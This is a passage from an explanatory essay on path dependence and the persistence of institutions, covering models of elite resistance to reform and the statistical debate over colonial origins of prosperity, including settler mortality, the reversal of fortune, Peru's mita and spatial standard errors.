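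In the Atlantic case, the Netherlands and the most absolutist traders differed by two points on a seven-point scale, where 1 means no regular limits on the ruler and 3 means real but slight limits. That gap was modest beside later changes, since the five traders' population-weighted average was 4 by 1800, but it might have mattered to a merchant whose ruler could seize his ships at will. If Henriques and Palma are right, Spain and Portugal were almost level with England in 1500, which would make the later divergence more dramatic but leave no substantial early gap to explain it.

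Acemoglu and Robinson describe the differences before the plague as small but do not measure them. The cities Dittmar and Bosshart studied had similar economies before 1348, which supports that description for prosperity, but their politics already differed. In Germany, the French deliberately created large differences by replacing whole bodies of law within a few years.

Together the tests give fair support to the idea that a society's earlier institutions affect what it gains or loses from a shock. They give much less support to the idea that slight differences in those institutions are enough to decide the outcome. The interaction in the Atlantic data would be just as large if the scores of 1 and 3 stood for very different kinds of state, since the calculation uses only the numbers. To test the effect of slight differences, historians would have to compare countries whose institutions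 were nearly indistinguishable before a shock, and the five Atlantic traders can't provide many such pairs.

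## Path dependence: why the new arrangement lasts

Acemoglu and Robinson's fourth claim is that the new arrangements lasted because they gave power and wealth to people who had reasons to preserve those arrangements. This would explain how the plague of 1348 and the Atlantic trade boom could still affect which countries are rich, long after both ended.

### Surviving unchanged, or changing along a path

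In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu says that an institution persists if it survives in its initial form. Path dependence allows institutions to change a great deal, as long as the direction of change depends strongly on where they started. His example is the contrast between Costa Rica and Guatemala after independence.

In the nineteenth century Guatemala and Costa Rica both turned to exporting coffee. The government that took power in Guatemala in 1871 made it easier for planters to acquire land that indigenous villages had held in common, and in 1877 it authorised officials to draft villagers to work on the estates. Colonial officials had also drafted labour, but the practice had largely lapsed after independence, and the government revived it under new laws and for a new crop. Costa Rica had few indigenous villages to draft from, and many families already farmed their own land. Its coffee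 exporters mostly bought from smallholders or paid wages. Colonial conditions had influenced how each country produced coffee, even though few colonial laws survived in either by 1900.

Scholars disagree about when the two paths separated. Mahoney (2001), in *Radical, Reformist and Aborted Liberalism*, traces Central America's regimes to the land and state-building reforms that leaders pursued during this liberal period. Guatemala and El Salvador came under military rule in the twentieth century, Costa Rica became a democracy, and Honduras and Nicaragua had more traditional dictatorships. Acemoglu puts more weight on conditions before the reforms, especially farm sizes and indigenous populations. The two accounts are compatible if those conditions limited what reformers could do, but the conditions explain less if leaders had more freedom to choose.

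### What starts a pattern and what keeps it going

In Arthur Stinchcombe's explanation, an arrangement produces effects, such as jobs, habits or loyal supporters, that reproduce it. This loop can continue without the event that started it.

The British income tax was abolished once before such a loop made it last. William Pitt's government introduced the tax in 1799 to pay for the war with France, and Parliament abolished it in 1816, the year after Waterloo. Robert Peel brought it back in 1842, supposedly for three years, to close a deficit and make up for cuts in import duties. It lasted because later budgets came to depend on it, and any government that wanted to drop it had to find the money elsewhere. William Gladstone planned in 1853 to phase it out by 1860 but failed, and Parliament still renews it every year.

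Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns, meaning that each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. The standard illustration, which Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes from W. Brian Arthur, is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. Start with one red and one white ball. Draw a ball at random, return it with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. The chance that the first *n* draws are all red is

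1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Ten reds in a row therefore happen on average once in 11 attempts, whereas a fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in a thousand. After many draws, the share of red balls settles at some value between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely.

Early draws have the largest effect on the final share. Fixing the first draw as red raises the expected final share of red from 50 to 67 per cent, while fixing the hundredth as red, when about half the balls are red, raises it by only half a point. Arthur likewise concluded that a subsidy for a technology is more likely to change the outcome if it comes early. In the coin model of drift, the effects of luck faded because part of every gap closed each decade. Nothing in the urn pulls the share back towards the middle, so early accidents do not cancel out, and people can end up with something worse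 than an option they passed over.

The urn is path dependent but does not lock in, because even when 90 per cent of the balls are red, one draw in ten is white. Lock-in needs stronger feedback. Suppose the chance of drawing red depends on the squares of the numbers of balls, so that two reds and one white give red a chance of 4/5 instead of 2/3. There is then a 54 per cent chance that the first colour drawn comes up on every later draw. Whether an institution is fairly durable or almost impossible to leave depends on the strength of the feedback, which historians can rarely measure. The distinction matters because people use the term "path dependence" loosely. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that the term began with the idea that small accidents could alter the course of history, and has grown to cover almost any process said to have increasing returns.

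### The typewriter and its critics

Paul David's 1985 example of path dependence was the QWERTY keyboard. The layout dates from the 1870s and spread with Remington's typewriters. Typists learned it because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout that was supposed to be faster, but hardly anyone switched. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

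The new arrangement fits the four conditions that Arthur thought produce increasing returns. High set-up costs give people a reason to stick with one option, and practice makes them better at using it. Each user gains when others choose the same option, and people try to pick the one they expect most others to choose.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the QWERTY example in 1990. They argued that the Navy's test was not properly controlled and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout took weeks to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who were given extra practice. If QWERTY is about as good as its rival, its survival is not evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology.

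In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis separated three degrees of path dependence, which people often confuse.

| Degree | What it means | What it would mean for the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice decided the outcome, but no harm came of it | Other layouts would have been about as good |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | A better layout appeared later, when switching cost more than it was worth |
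| Third | A better option was known and worth its cost, but people did not take it | Switching would have paid, and the world still kept QWERTY |

They argued that only the third degree challenges the idea that markets work well, and that it should be rare because somebody can profit by correcting the mistake. The owner of a much better keyboard could give away machines or train typists for free, then recover the cost through a patent. Investors would supply the money if they expected the layout to win.

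Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing technologies, but he replies that second-degree path dependence matters a great deal to anyone explaining why societies developed as they did, even if no policymaker could have done better at the time. He adds that the argument about investors fails for institutions. Nobody can patent an independent court or sell shares in a constitution, and the patents and capital markets that would help a better keyboard succeed are themselves institutions that somebody had to create. Liebowitz and Margolis probably have the better case on keyboards, but this does little to weaken the argument about political rules.

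### Sequences that reinforce and sequences that react

Mahoney's *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000) sets stricter conditions. The early events in a sequence must matter much more than the later ones and be impossible to explain from prior conditions, and what follows them must be close to deterministic. Mahoney describes two types of sequence that can meet these conditions.

In a self-reinforcing sequence, a pattern reproduces itself. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), an essay on Mahoney's work, gives the example of American transport. The interstate highway programme of the 1950s favoured cars over trains, and it is now hard to build a passenger railway that covers its costs. In a reactive sequence, each event provokes the next, which may push in a different direction. Guatemala's later history could be read this way. A land reform in 1952 took unused land from large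 owners, including the American United Fruit Company. A CIA-backed coup reversed the reform in 1954, and a failed revolt by army officers in 1960 grew into a civil war that lasted until 1996. Each step is hard to explain without the one before.

The main example in the Nobel lecture may not meet Mahoney's conditions for path dependence. Acemoglu calls change path dependent when it depends strongly on initial conditions, such as Guatemala's large estates, whereas Mahoney calls a sequence path dependent only if initial conditions cannot explain how it began. If farm sizes decided what the two countries did with coffee, the case is path dependent by Acemoglu's definition but not by Mahoney's.

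Near-determinism is also a demanding standard for historical cases. Pierson avoids this problem by reserving "path dependence" for self-reinforcing processes, in which leaving an arrangement becomes harder over time. This definition excludes much interesting history, but it gives researchers something definite to look for.

### Why politics may be harder to reverse than markets

Pierson argues that four features of politics encourage this kind of feedback:

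- **Collective action.** People join a party or movement partly because they expect others to, so an organisation that has survived its early years is hard to displace.
- **Binding rules.** Laws apply even to people who dislike them, and people build careers and skills around them. In an example from Douglass North, if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.
- **Authority.** People in office can change the rules to make it easier to stay there, so a small advantage in power can grow into a large one.
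- **Obscurity.** Politics has nothing like prices or profits to show that a policy is failing, and people tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe.

The point about authority is closest to Acemoglu and Robinson's account, although their idea of drift works best if such feedback is weak while differences are small.

Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations as evidence. Skocpol found 58 that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it about a century or more after they began. This persistence is impressive, but the sample includes only associations that became very large, and steady demand for what they offered could have kept them going without any feedback.

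Pierson also thinks mistakes are harder to correct in politics than in markets, because a badly run parliament rarely loses its citizens to a competitor. Politicians have short time horizons, because the drawbacks of reform tend to come before the next election and the benefits after it. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's finances in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." People who write rules also often make them hard to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold office one day.

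Governments, unlike markets, can also order everyone to switch at once. On 3 September 1967 Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, although more than 80 per cent of voters had rejected the idea in 1955. Pierson mentions Britain's adoption of metric units as a similar case but warns against making too much of it, because the main obstacle was coordination and the costs were fairly low. Drivers do not much care which side they use as long as everyone uses the same one. Serfdom and forced labour are different, because the people in charge benefit from keeping them.

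### When an elite turns down a richer economy

Acemoglu distinguishes two kinds of elite that might block a change that would make their country richer. Economic losers would lose income to other groups. Political losers could recover the lost income if they stayed in office, but fear that the change would cost them power first. Friedrich von Gentz, an adviser to the Austrian chancellor Metternich, did not want ordinary people to become prosperous and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

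The model of political losers compares what an elite receives in three situations. It receives uC per period if it blocks the change, uA if it allows the change and keeps power, and uB if it allows the change and loses power. The highest is uA and the lowest is uB. The probability of losing power is p, and the elite faces this risk once, in the period after the change. Whoever holds power after that keeps it for good. The discount factor, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the elite values the next period relative to this one, so a higher δ means more patience. The two choices are then worth:

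- blocking: uC ÷ (1 − δ)
- allowing: uA + δ × [(1 − p) × uA + p × uB] ÷ (1 − δ)

Blocking is worth more whenever

δ > (uA − uC) ÷ (p × (uA − uB))

Suppose uA is 1.2, uB is 0.6, uC is 1.0 and p is 0.5. The elite then blocks the change if its discount factor is above 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. An elite with a discount factor of 0.9 blocks, because blocking is worth 10 and allowing the change is worth 9.3. If p is only 0.2, the threshold rises to 1.67. No discount factor can be that high, so the elite never blocks.

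With the same numbers, a more patient elite resists reform more, because it gives more weight to later losses. Reform brings the elite a certain gain of 0.2 in the first period, but from the second period on, with p at 0.5, it can expect 0.9 on average instead of 1.0.

Pierson expects the opposite, because in his account short-sighted politicians leave things as they are. The two arguments differ because the benefit of reform comes first in Acemoglu's model, while the cost comes first in Pierson's account. If the example with p at 0.2 also includes a one-off cost of 0.5, the elite loses 0.3 in the first period and gains an average of 0.08 in every later one. It then allows the change only if its discount factor is above about 0.79, so more patience now leads to more reform. To predict whether long time horizons help, a researcher would first need to know whether a reform is costly at the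 start or dangerous later.

Under the same formula, a foreign threat can end the blocking. If the threat makes the status quo worse and lowers uC from 1.0 to 0.8, the threshold in the first example rises to 1.33 and the elite accepts the change. Russia's rulers had worried that railways and factories would stir up unrest, but after losing the Crimean War in 1856, they abolished serfdom and encouraged railway building.

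An elite can also look for a safer version of the change. Suppose licensing the new industries to its friends yields 1.1 instead of 1.2 but cuts the risk of losing power to 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 10.55, compared with 10 for blocking the change and 9.3 for full reform. The economy grows somewhat and the laws change, but the same people stay in charge. This path dependence without persistence may describe many real governments better than outright refusal does.

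### Virtuous and vicious circles

Acemoglu and Robinson use these mechanisms to explain why both inclusive and extractive institutions last. In a virtuous circle, rules that spread opportunity also spread the money and organisation people need to defend those rules. In a vicious circle, extractive rules enrich the people who run them, which attracts rivals who may seize power without changing the system. In Sierra Leone, British officials set up boards that bought farmers' crops below the world price, and the governments that followed independence in 1961 kept them. According to *Why Nations Fail*, coffee growers received about half the world price in the mid-1960s and about a quarter by 1985. President Siaka Stevens also tore up the railway to the south, where his opponents had their support, although it carried the region's exports.

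Examples like this cannot show how strong the circles are. If every arrangement had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, without any feedback, 37 per cent would still last a century. With a circle, the yearly chance of collapse should fall as an arrangement ages, just as later draws matter less in the urn.

Even this would not be conclusive, because regimes can appear to become stronger with age when none of them does. Suppose half of a group of regimes have a 2 per cent risk of collapse each year and the other half 0.2 per cent, and these risks never change. The average risk among the survivors falls from 1.1 to about 0.45 per cent over a century, because the fragile regimes tend to collapse first. Cases in which a circle broke are more informative, because they show what the feedback could not withstand.

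Medieval Venice grew rich partly through a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed at home funded a voyage, and the merchant who sailed could contribute no money and still keep a quarter of the profit. Men without capital could therefore become wealthy, and newly rich families gained seats on the city's Great Council. From 1297 the established families restricted council membership, which was in effect hereditary by 1323. They then kept outsiders away from the most profitable trade. Acemoglu, drawing on research by Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler, says this undermined the foundations of the city's earlier prosperity.

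Venice is a difficult case for the virtuous circle because trade under open rules made some families rich enough to shut the rest out, which is the opposite of what the circle should produce. The damage from the closure also took a long time to appear. The council at first grew to more than a thousand members, and Venice remained one of the largest and richest cities in Europe for at least two more centuries. Portuguese ships and Ottoman wars contributed to its later decline, so the closure was not the only cause.

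**The American Progressive Era.** The United States also had concentrated wealth by 1900, but its politics moved the other way. Acemoglu attributes the reforms to a shift in power away from large corporations, and credits them with opening the way for industries such as car making, in which workers could bargain for a share of the gains. This does not explain the shift itself, which happened partly because farmers and workers could already vote, and journalists such as Ida Tarbell, who published a history of Standard Oil, could investigate the companies. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil. In 1913 voters gained the right to elect senators, whom state legislatures had chosen until then.

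The contrast with Venice makes sense if the outcome depends on who holds de jure power when wealth becomes concentrated. In Venice the richest families sat on the body that decided who could join it, whereas in the United States millions of people outside the corporate elite had votes. But the reforms were less of a defeat for business than this suggests. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that large firms wanted much of the regulation and helped to write it, and in 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up US Steel. The circle protected people who already had some power, but it did little for Black citizens in the South, where states were taking the vote away from most of them.

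**China.** China is the largest test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because its economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978 under a single ruling party. They argued in *Why Nations Fail* that China had made its economic institutions much more inclusive, by letting farmers sell their surplus and allowing private firms, while its political institutions stayed extractive. Like Soviet growth, they argued, China's could continue while it adopted existing technology, but would run out unless its politics opened too. They pointed to Dai Guofang, whose private steel company threatened state-owned rivals and whom the authorities arrested in 2004. Acemoglu's more recent reason for doubt is a study he wrote with two colleagues, which found that Chinese academics change their research topics to please the deans and party officials who control promotions. This makes it harder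 for the state to get innovation by ordering it.

China's growth has slowed since the book appeared in 2012, from about 8 per cent that year to an official rate of about 5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that actual growth in 2024 was below 3 per cent. The slowdown fits the forecast, but almost any country slows as it catches up, and China also has a shrinking workforce and a property slump that began in 2021. Other evidence fits the forecast poorly. Chinese companies dominate the manufacture of solar panels, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. It is hard to attribute these successes to copying alone.

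China's politics have not opened either. The party admitted private entrepreneurs as members in the early 2000s, abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and in 2020 halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma. This looks like an elite choosing the safer version of change. The model of political losers does not imply that growth under such an elite must eventually end, a prediction that comes only from the separate argument about innovation.

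Acemoglu and Robinson did not say when growth would run out, so their forecast is hard to prove wrong. One could test it by fixing an income level in advance, such as half of American income per head, adjusted for prices. South Korea passed that level after it became a democracy. Singapore passed it under a party that has governed since 1959, though with courts that investors trust. China was at a little over 30 per cent of American income in 2024. It would reach half in about 2040 at official growth rates, or several decades later if Rhodium is right.

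## Do the effects of colonial institutions persist? The statistical evidence and its critics

If institutions sustain themselves, as Acemoglu and Robinson claim, places that European empires governed differently should still differ today. Former colonies are useful for testing this because the colonisers introduced very different rules in different places. But they did not assign those rules at random. A place that attracted settlers may have had good soil or a good harbour, and might have become rich under almost any rules.

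Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, looked for something that had influenced colonial rule but has no bearing on income today. They chose the rate at which Europeans died of disease. Where settlers could expect to survive, many came, and they fought for the rights they had had at home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonial powers ran small states designed to extract labour, taxes and minerals, and local elites took these over at independence. The argument is a chain:

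likely settler mortality → settlement → early institutions → current institutions → current income

Europeans knew about the risks. When Britain could no longer send its convicts to America, a parliamentary committee considered an island up the Gambia River. It decided that the death rate there would be too high even for convicts, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

Acemoglu and colleagues took most of their death rates from the historian Philip Curtin, who compiled nineteenth-century military records. Spain and Portugal kept poor records of their soldiers, so for much of Latin America the researchers used the deaths of Catholic bishops, scaled up to match the soldiers' rates. The rates are annual deaths per 1,000 soldiers, assuming that a new soldier replaces each one who dies, so an epidemic can push the figure above 1,000. Sorting the 64 former colonies into four groups by mortality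 shows the whole chain at once.

| Deaths per 1,000 a year | Europeans in the population, 1900 | Limits on rulers, 1900 (1 to 7) | Protection from expropriation, 1985–95 (0 to 10) | Typical income per head, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 32% | 3.7 | 7.9 | $7,300 |
| 65 to 78 | 26% | 3.4 | 6.5 | $4,400 |
| 78 to 280 | 8% | 1.1 | 6.0 | $2,300 |
| 280 or more | 0.5% | 1.0 | 5.9 | $1,300 |

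Every column changes in the predicted direction, but the 1900 scores for the deadliest places are low partly because the researchers gave the lowest possible score to any country that was still a colony. From the second group to the last, income falls by about 70 per cent but protection from expropriation by only 0.6 points. Either the index leaves out much of what matters about institutions, or something besides institutions made the unhealthiest colonies poor.

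### What the instrument can and cannot do

Settler mortality serves here as an instrumental variable, a tool that the study of French occupation in Germany also used. An instrument affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. *Do Institutions Cause Prosperity?*, an online tutorial that reruns the 2001 analysis, compares an instrument to a coin toss that decides which patients get a drug. The toss cures nobody, so if the patients who got heads recover more often, the drug must be responsible.

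Acemoglu updated the estimate in his Nobel lecture, and his figures show how the method works. Where the natural logarithm of settler mortality is one unit higher, meaning about 2.7 times as many deaths, the Rule of Law score today is 0.41 points lower and the logarithm of income is 0.61 lower. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the 0.41 points must have caused the whole loss of 0.61. The effect of one full point is therefore

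0.61 ÷ 0.41 = 1.5

which multiplies income by about 4.5, against about 2.5 in the simple comparison of countries.

Oddly, the more careful method finds the larger effect. If rich countries can afford better courts, the simple comparison should exaggerate the effect of courts on income, and using the instrument should lower the estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2001, when the instrument raised the effect of a point on the expropriation index from 0.52 to 0.94. They attributed the increase to measurement error, which affects any index of institutions and weakens a simple correlation. But the instrumented estimate would be too high if mortality were also linked to lower income by another route, because the method counts all of the lost income as an effect of institutions.

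The 2001 estimate implied that institutions like Chile's could, in the long run, multiply Nigeria's income by nearly eight. Chile was then about twelve times as rich as Nigeria. Acemoglu and colleagues called the estimated increase an upper bound, since part of the gap between the two countries' institutional scores may be measurement error.

Acemoglu also reports in the lecture that the estimated relationship has an R² of 0.51, but he warns in a footnote that this doesn't necessarily mean colonial history explains half of the income differences among former colonies. He gets the same figure when he compares income directly with settler mortality and leaves out institutions, so it doesn't show how mortality and income are connected. His more modest estimate is that about 41 per cent of the variation in current institutions among former colonies may have colonial roots. In a working paper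 version of the study, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) had claimed that institutions explain about three-quarters of the income differences.

### Borrowed death rates

In a 2012 comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, David Albouy challenged the mortality data at the start of the paper's causal chain. He found that Acemoglu and colleagues had given 36 of their 64 countries a death rate from another country, usually on mistaken or conflicting evidence. He also found that they had combined the death rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers, many of the soldiers on campaign, in a way that favoured their hypothesis. When he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and expropriation risk was no longer robust.

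Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that Albouy had to discard almost 60 per cent of the sample to get this result, although there was plenty of evidence about how Europeans died in the countries he dropped. They rejected his distinction between campaigns and ordinary service, saying that colonial soldiers did much the same things in both and that he had applied it inconsistently. They agreed that some of the highest rates were too high to be typical, and capped them at 250 per 1,000, the maximum that the leading authority of the time had given for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, they reported, their own result held even in the 28 countries whose data Albouy accepted.

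The cap on the mortality estimates is reasonable, since a settler who expected a one in five chance of dying within a year would hardly have cared whether the true figure was higher. The result also held with caps of 100, 350 and 400. But Acemoglu and colleagues argued that a single country, Gambia, largely drove Albouy's results in the smaller sample. If one country can influence the results that much, 28 observations are too few to settle the matter for either side.

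### Disease, schooling and the tropics

Even perfectly measured death rates could not isolate the effect of institutions if the diseases that killed settlers also affect income today. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that malaria and yellow fever, which caused about 80 per cent of European deaths in the tropics, were much milder for adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, local troops in the British army died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain. The rates for British troops there were 70 to 170.

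John McArthur and Jeffrey Sachs accepted that institutions mattered, but argued that health had its own effect. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for the share of the population living with malaria, the estimated effect of institutions fell from 0.94 to 0.69, and when they controlled for infant mortality, it fell to 0.55. They thought these estimates were too low, because countries with better institutions are better at controlling disease, so part of the apparent effect of health is due to institutions. They also tried using only the historical presence of yellow fever as the instrument, since the disease has largely disappeared and can hardly be keeping anyone poor now, and got an estimate of 0.91, close to the original. This is a clever test, though places that once had yellow fever also share tropical soils and climate.

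Sachs returned to the question in 2003 with an index of how easily malaria spreads, based on climate and local mosquito species and therefore unaffected by a country's wealth. He found that malaria lowered income even after allowing for institutions. Acemoglu and Johnson studied the health campaigns of the mid-twentieth century and reported in 2007 that countries with larger gains in life expectancy did not gain more income per head. David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink replied in 2014 that this result depended on ignoring countries' initial health and income. The dispute is unresolved. If disease directly lowers income by even a moderate amount, the estimated effect of institutions is too large.

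Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer also objected in 2004 that indices of expropriation risk or the rule of law measure how governments have recently behaved rather than the lasting rules that constrain them. Singapore scored very well because its leaders chose to respect property, and different leaders might have chosen otherwise. The objection is weaker if institutions include enforcement as well as written law, as they do in Acemoglu's definition. It still matters for persistence, because a ruler's good behaviour can end when the ruler leaves power, so a high score in one decade need not reflect anything that colonists set up.

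Their other objection was that settlers brought skills and schooling as well as laws. Low settler mortality might therefore have made countries richer through education, which would violate the assumption that mortality affects income only through institutions. Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson replied in 2014, using historical differences in Protestant missionary activity and early school enrolment to predict schooling today. When they also accounted for institutions, the estimated effect of a year of schooling shrank to roughly what studies of individual workers find, while the effect of institutions remained large. They also argued that the early colonists of North America were no better educated than the Spanish conquerors further south. This is a fairly good answer, but it needs a second instrument with its own assumptions, and missionaries may have changed more than schooling.

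### The reversal of fortune

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson gave a different answer to the geography argument in 2002. They found that among former colonies, places that were richer in 1500 tended to be poorer by the late twentieth century. The Aztec, Inca and Mughal lands had large cities and dense populations when Europeans arrived, while the territories that became the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had few cities or none. On average, a former colony where the share of people living in cities was 10 percentage points lower in 1500 is about twice as rich today.

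A permanent handicap such as poor soil cannot explain why the ranking reversed. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that where there were many people to exploit, Europeans found it profitable to take over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In empty or thinly populated places, they had to do the work themselves and wanted rules that protected them.

The importance of geography can change, however. Heavy temperate soils were worth little to farmers without iron ploughs and draught animals, and coal was worth little before steam engines. The timing counts against the farming version of this argument. Acemoglu and colleagues date the reversal mainly to the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when industry spread, but European crops and ploughs had reached the Americas long before.

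Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman pointed out in 2014 that the reversal concerns places, and that the people living in many of them had changed. Most Americans and Australians descend from people who lived elsewhere in 1500. When the three economists traced today's populations back to where their ancestors lived, the reversal disappeared, and descendants of people from richer societies tended to be richer. This fits an institutional explanation if migrants took their institutions with them, but it fits equally well if they took skills or habits, which is close to the objection about schooling.

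### A boundary in Peru

Comparing whole countries will always leave room for such arguments, because countries such as Nigeria and Australia differ in too many ways. Melissa Dell reduced the problem in 2010 by comparing neighbouring districts in southern Peru. From 1573 to 1812 the Spanish required more than 200 indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Only communities inside the boundary of this labour draft, the *mita*, had to supply workers.

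Dell studied a stretch of the boundary where altitude and other conditions were similar on both sides. If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a sudden difference in living standards there is likely to come from the *mita*. She found that households inside the old *mita* area consume about 25 per cent less today, and that stunted growth among children there is about six percentage points more common.

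She argues that Spanish officials discouraged large estates inside the boundary because estate owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, estate owners had secure land titles and enough influence to get roads built. Districts inside the boundary still have fewer good roads and more families who grow food mainly for themselves. The estates were far from inclusive, so the study partly compares two kinds of extractive arrangement, one of which had more lasting benefits.

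The design is much better than a comparison of countries, and the effect has outlasted the *mita* by two centuries. But the *mita* boundary divides the southern Andes into two large blocks, and households within a block have much in common besides their history.

### When unrelated maps agree

Places near one another tend to be alike because they share weather, soil, trade routes and governments, so a map of almost anything shows patches of high and low values. Suppose one map shows where medieval monasteries stood and another shows where people now own the most bicycles. If both are patchy, a few patches may overlap by chance, and a researcher with 250 towns will seem to have 250 independent pieces of evidence for a connection when there are only a dozen or so.

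Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, measured how serious this problem is. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and generated two independent maps of random noise, each with realistic patches of similar values. They treated one map as the historical variable and the other as the modern outcome, tested whether the first predicted the second, and repeated the exercise many times.

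Researchers judge such a test by its *t*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A value beyond about 2 in either direction should occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time. In the simulation it occurred 38 per cent of the time, and values beyond 4 occurred 8 per cent of the time. To keep the risk of error at 5 per cent, the threshold would have had to be 4.4. The patches made the variance of an average about 20 times as large as it would be for unconnected towns, so an average over 250 towns was only about as precise as one over 12 unconnected towns.

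In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) replaced the historical variable in 27 published studies with noise. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern data better than the real variable did.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 studies in major journals. They controlled for broad geographic trends with a flexible function of location, and estimated uncertainty by treating a few large regions, usually four, as the independent units. The table gives the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship.

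| Study | Original | With the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and property rights | under 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Reversal of fortune | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| The *mita* and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Inquisition trials and income in Spain | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Folklore that punishes tricksters, and trust | 0.004 | 0.03 |

Only the last two of the 30 studies passed at the usual 5 per cent level. Two others came close, including one that links medieval pogroms to votes for the Nazis.

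Adding three terms for broad spatial patterns cut the link between settler mortality and institutions by more than half. This is damaging because the method estimates the effect of institutions by dividing by that link, and if the true link could be close to zero, the division can produce almost any answer. In 2001, Acemoglu and colleagues had already found that the link fell from −0.61 to −0.34 (standard error 0.18) when they added distance from the equator and indicators for continents. They also reported in a footnote that the relationship was weaker within Africa, and that on their main index the effect of institutions there was not statistically significant.

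### How much the correction proves

Conley and Kelly say they have not disproved any study. An effect can be real even if the data are too coarse to measure it, and in their view the legacies of history could be overwhelming or trivial. They tested only one regression per study, and a different set of controls could have changed the result.

Defenders can also argue that the corrections are strict. With four regions, a *t*-statistic has to reach about 3.2 instead of 2, so moderate effects will often fall short of significance. Removing broad trends may also remove some of the variation the theory relies on. Africa was deadlier to Europeans than North America, and comparing countries only with their neighbours ignores that difference. But Acemoglu and colleagues defended their instrument partly by arguing that malaria varies with local conditions, even within Madagascar or southern India,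 so mortality was unlikely to stand in for simple geography. If so, comparisons between neighbours should have preserved more of the result than they did.

The dispute over the *mita* is more about the precision of the estimated effect than its size. When Dell's own analysis controlled for latitude and longitude, the estimated effect on consumption was about as large as in her other specifications, but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

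If every effect were zero, chance would produce about 1.5 passes out of 30 at the 5 per cent level, close to the two observed. But about half of the 30 probabilities would then be above 0.5, and only five are. Many of the effects may be real but too hard to measure with so few independent regions. Or journals may have published these studies because the raw data looked impressive, which would also produce low probabilities. We cannot decide between these explanations by running more regressions on the same maps, but evidence about what happened in the intervening centuries might help.

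### The centuries in between

Gareth Austin, a historian of Africa, objected in 2008 that the reversal argument compresses history. It connects conditions in 1500 to incomes in the late twentieth century and treats the period between as a channel for the effect. Austin thought this left out much of what Africans had done before and during colonial rule.

Ghana had few European settlers, so the settler mortality account predicts extractive institutions and little growth. But in the 1890s and 1900s African farmers bought or rented forest land, planted cocoa with their own savings and labour, and by 1911 had made the colony the world's largest cocoa exporter. British officials neither planned nor organised this. Later governments, colonial and independent, used a marketing board to pay farmers well below the world price. In a regression of 1995 income on settler mortality, Ghana would appear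 to confirm the account, but the result would reflect neither the boom nor the policy that damaged it.

The complaint doesn't refute the statistics, because a cause can have a real average effect across 64 countries even if each country took an indirect path. But if the effect depends on decisions governments made in the 1940s or 1960s, calling it a legacy of the 1700s is misleading, and a country could have escaped it by deciding differently.

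Robbert Maseland found in 2018 that the influence of colonial history on African institutions and incomes had declined since independence, while older features such as geography and precolonial conditions were regaining importance. On this view, colonialism was a large disturbance from which countries are slowly returning to earlier paths. A study of a single recent year cannot detect this decline, because it would still find a colonial effect even if that effect had halved since 1960. However, Maseland's trend covers only about half a century, and the same spatial problem affects any comparison among some 50 neighbouring countries.

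More recent work also counts against the idea that these effects are permanent. Morten Jerven and Marvin Suesse reported in 2025 that some prominent findings about Africa did not replicate when they examined long-term trends in its institutions. In 2026 Vlad Surdea-Hernea and Letitia-Elena-Maria Roman found that the COVID-19 pandemic had weakened a legacy of Ottoman-era corruption in Romanian healthcare. They argue that a crisis can quickly erode even a centuries-old legacy if it disrupts the everyday behaviour that sustains it, such as customary favours or obligations.

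### Lasting effects are not amplified differences

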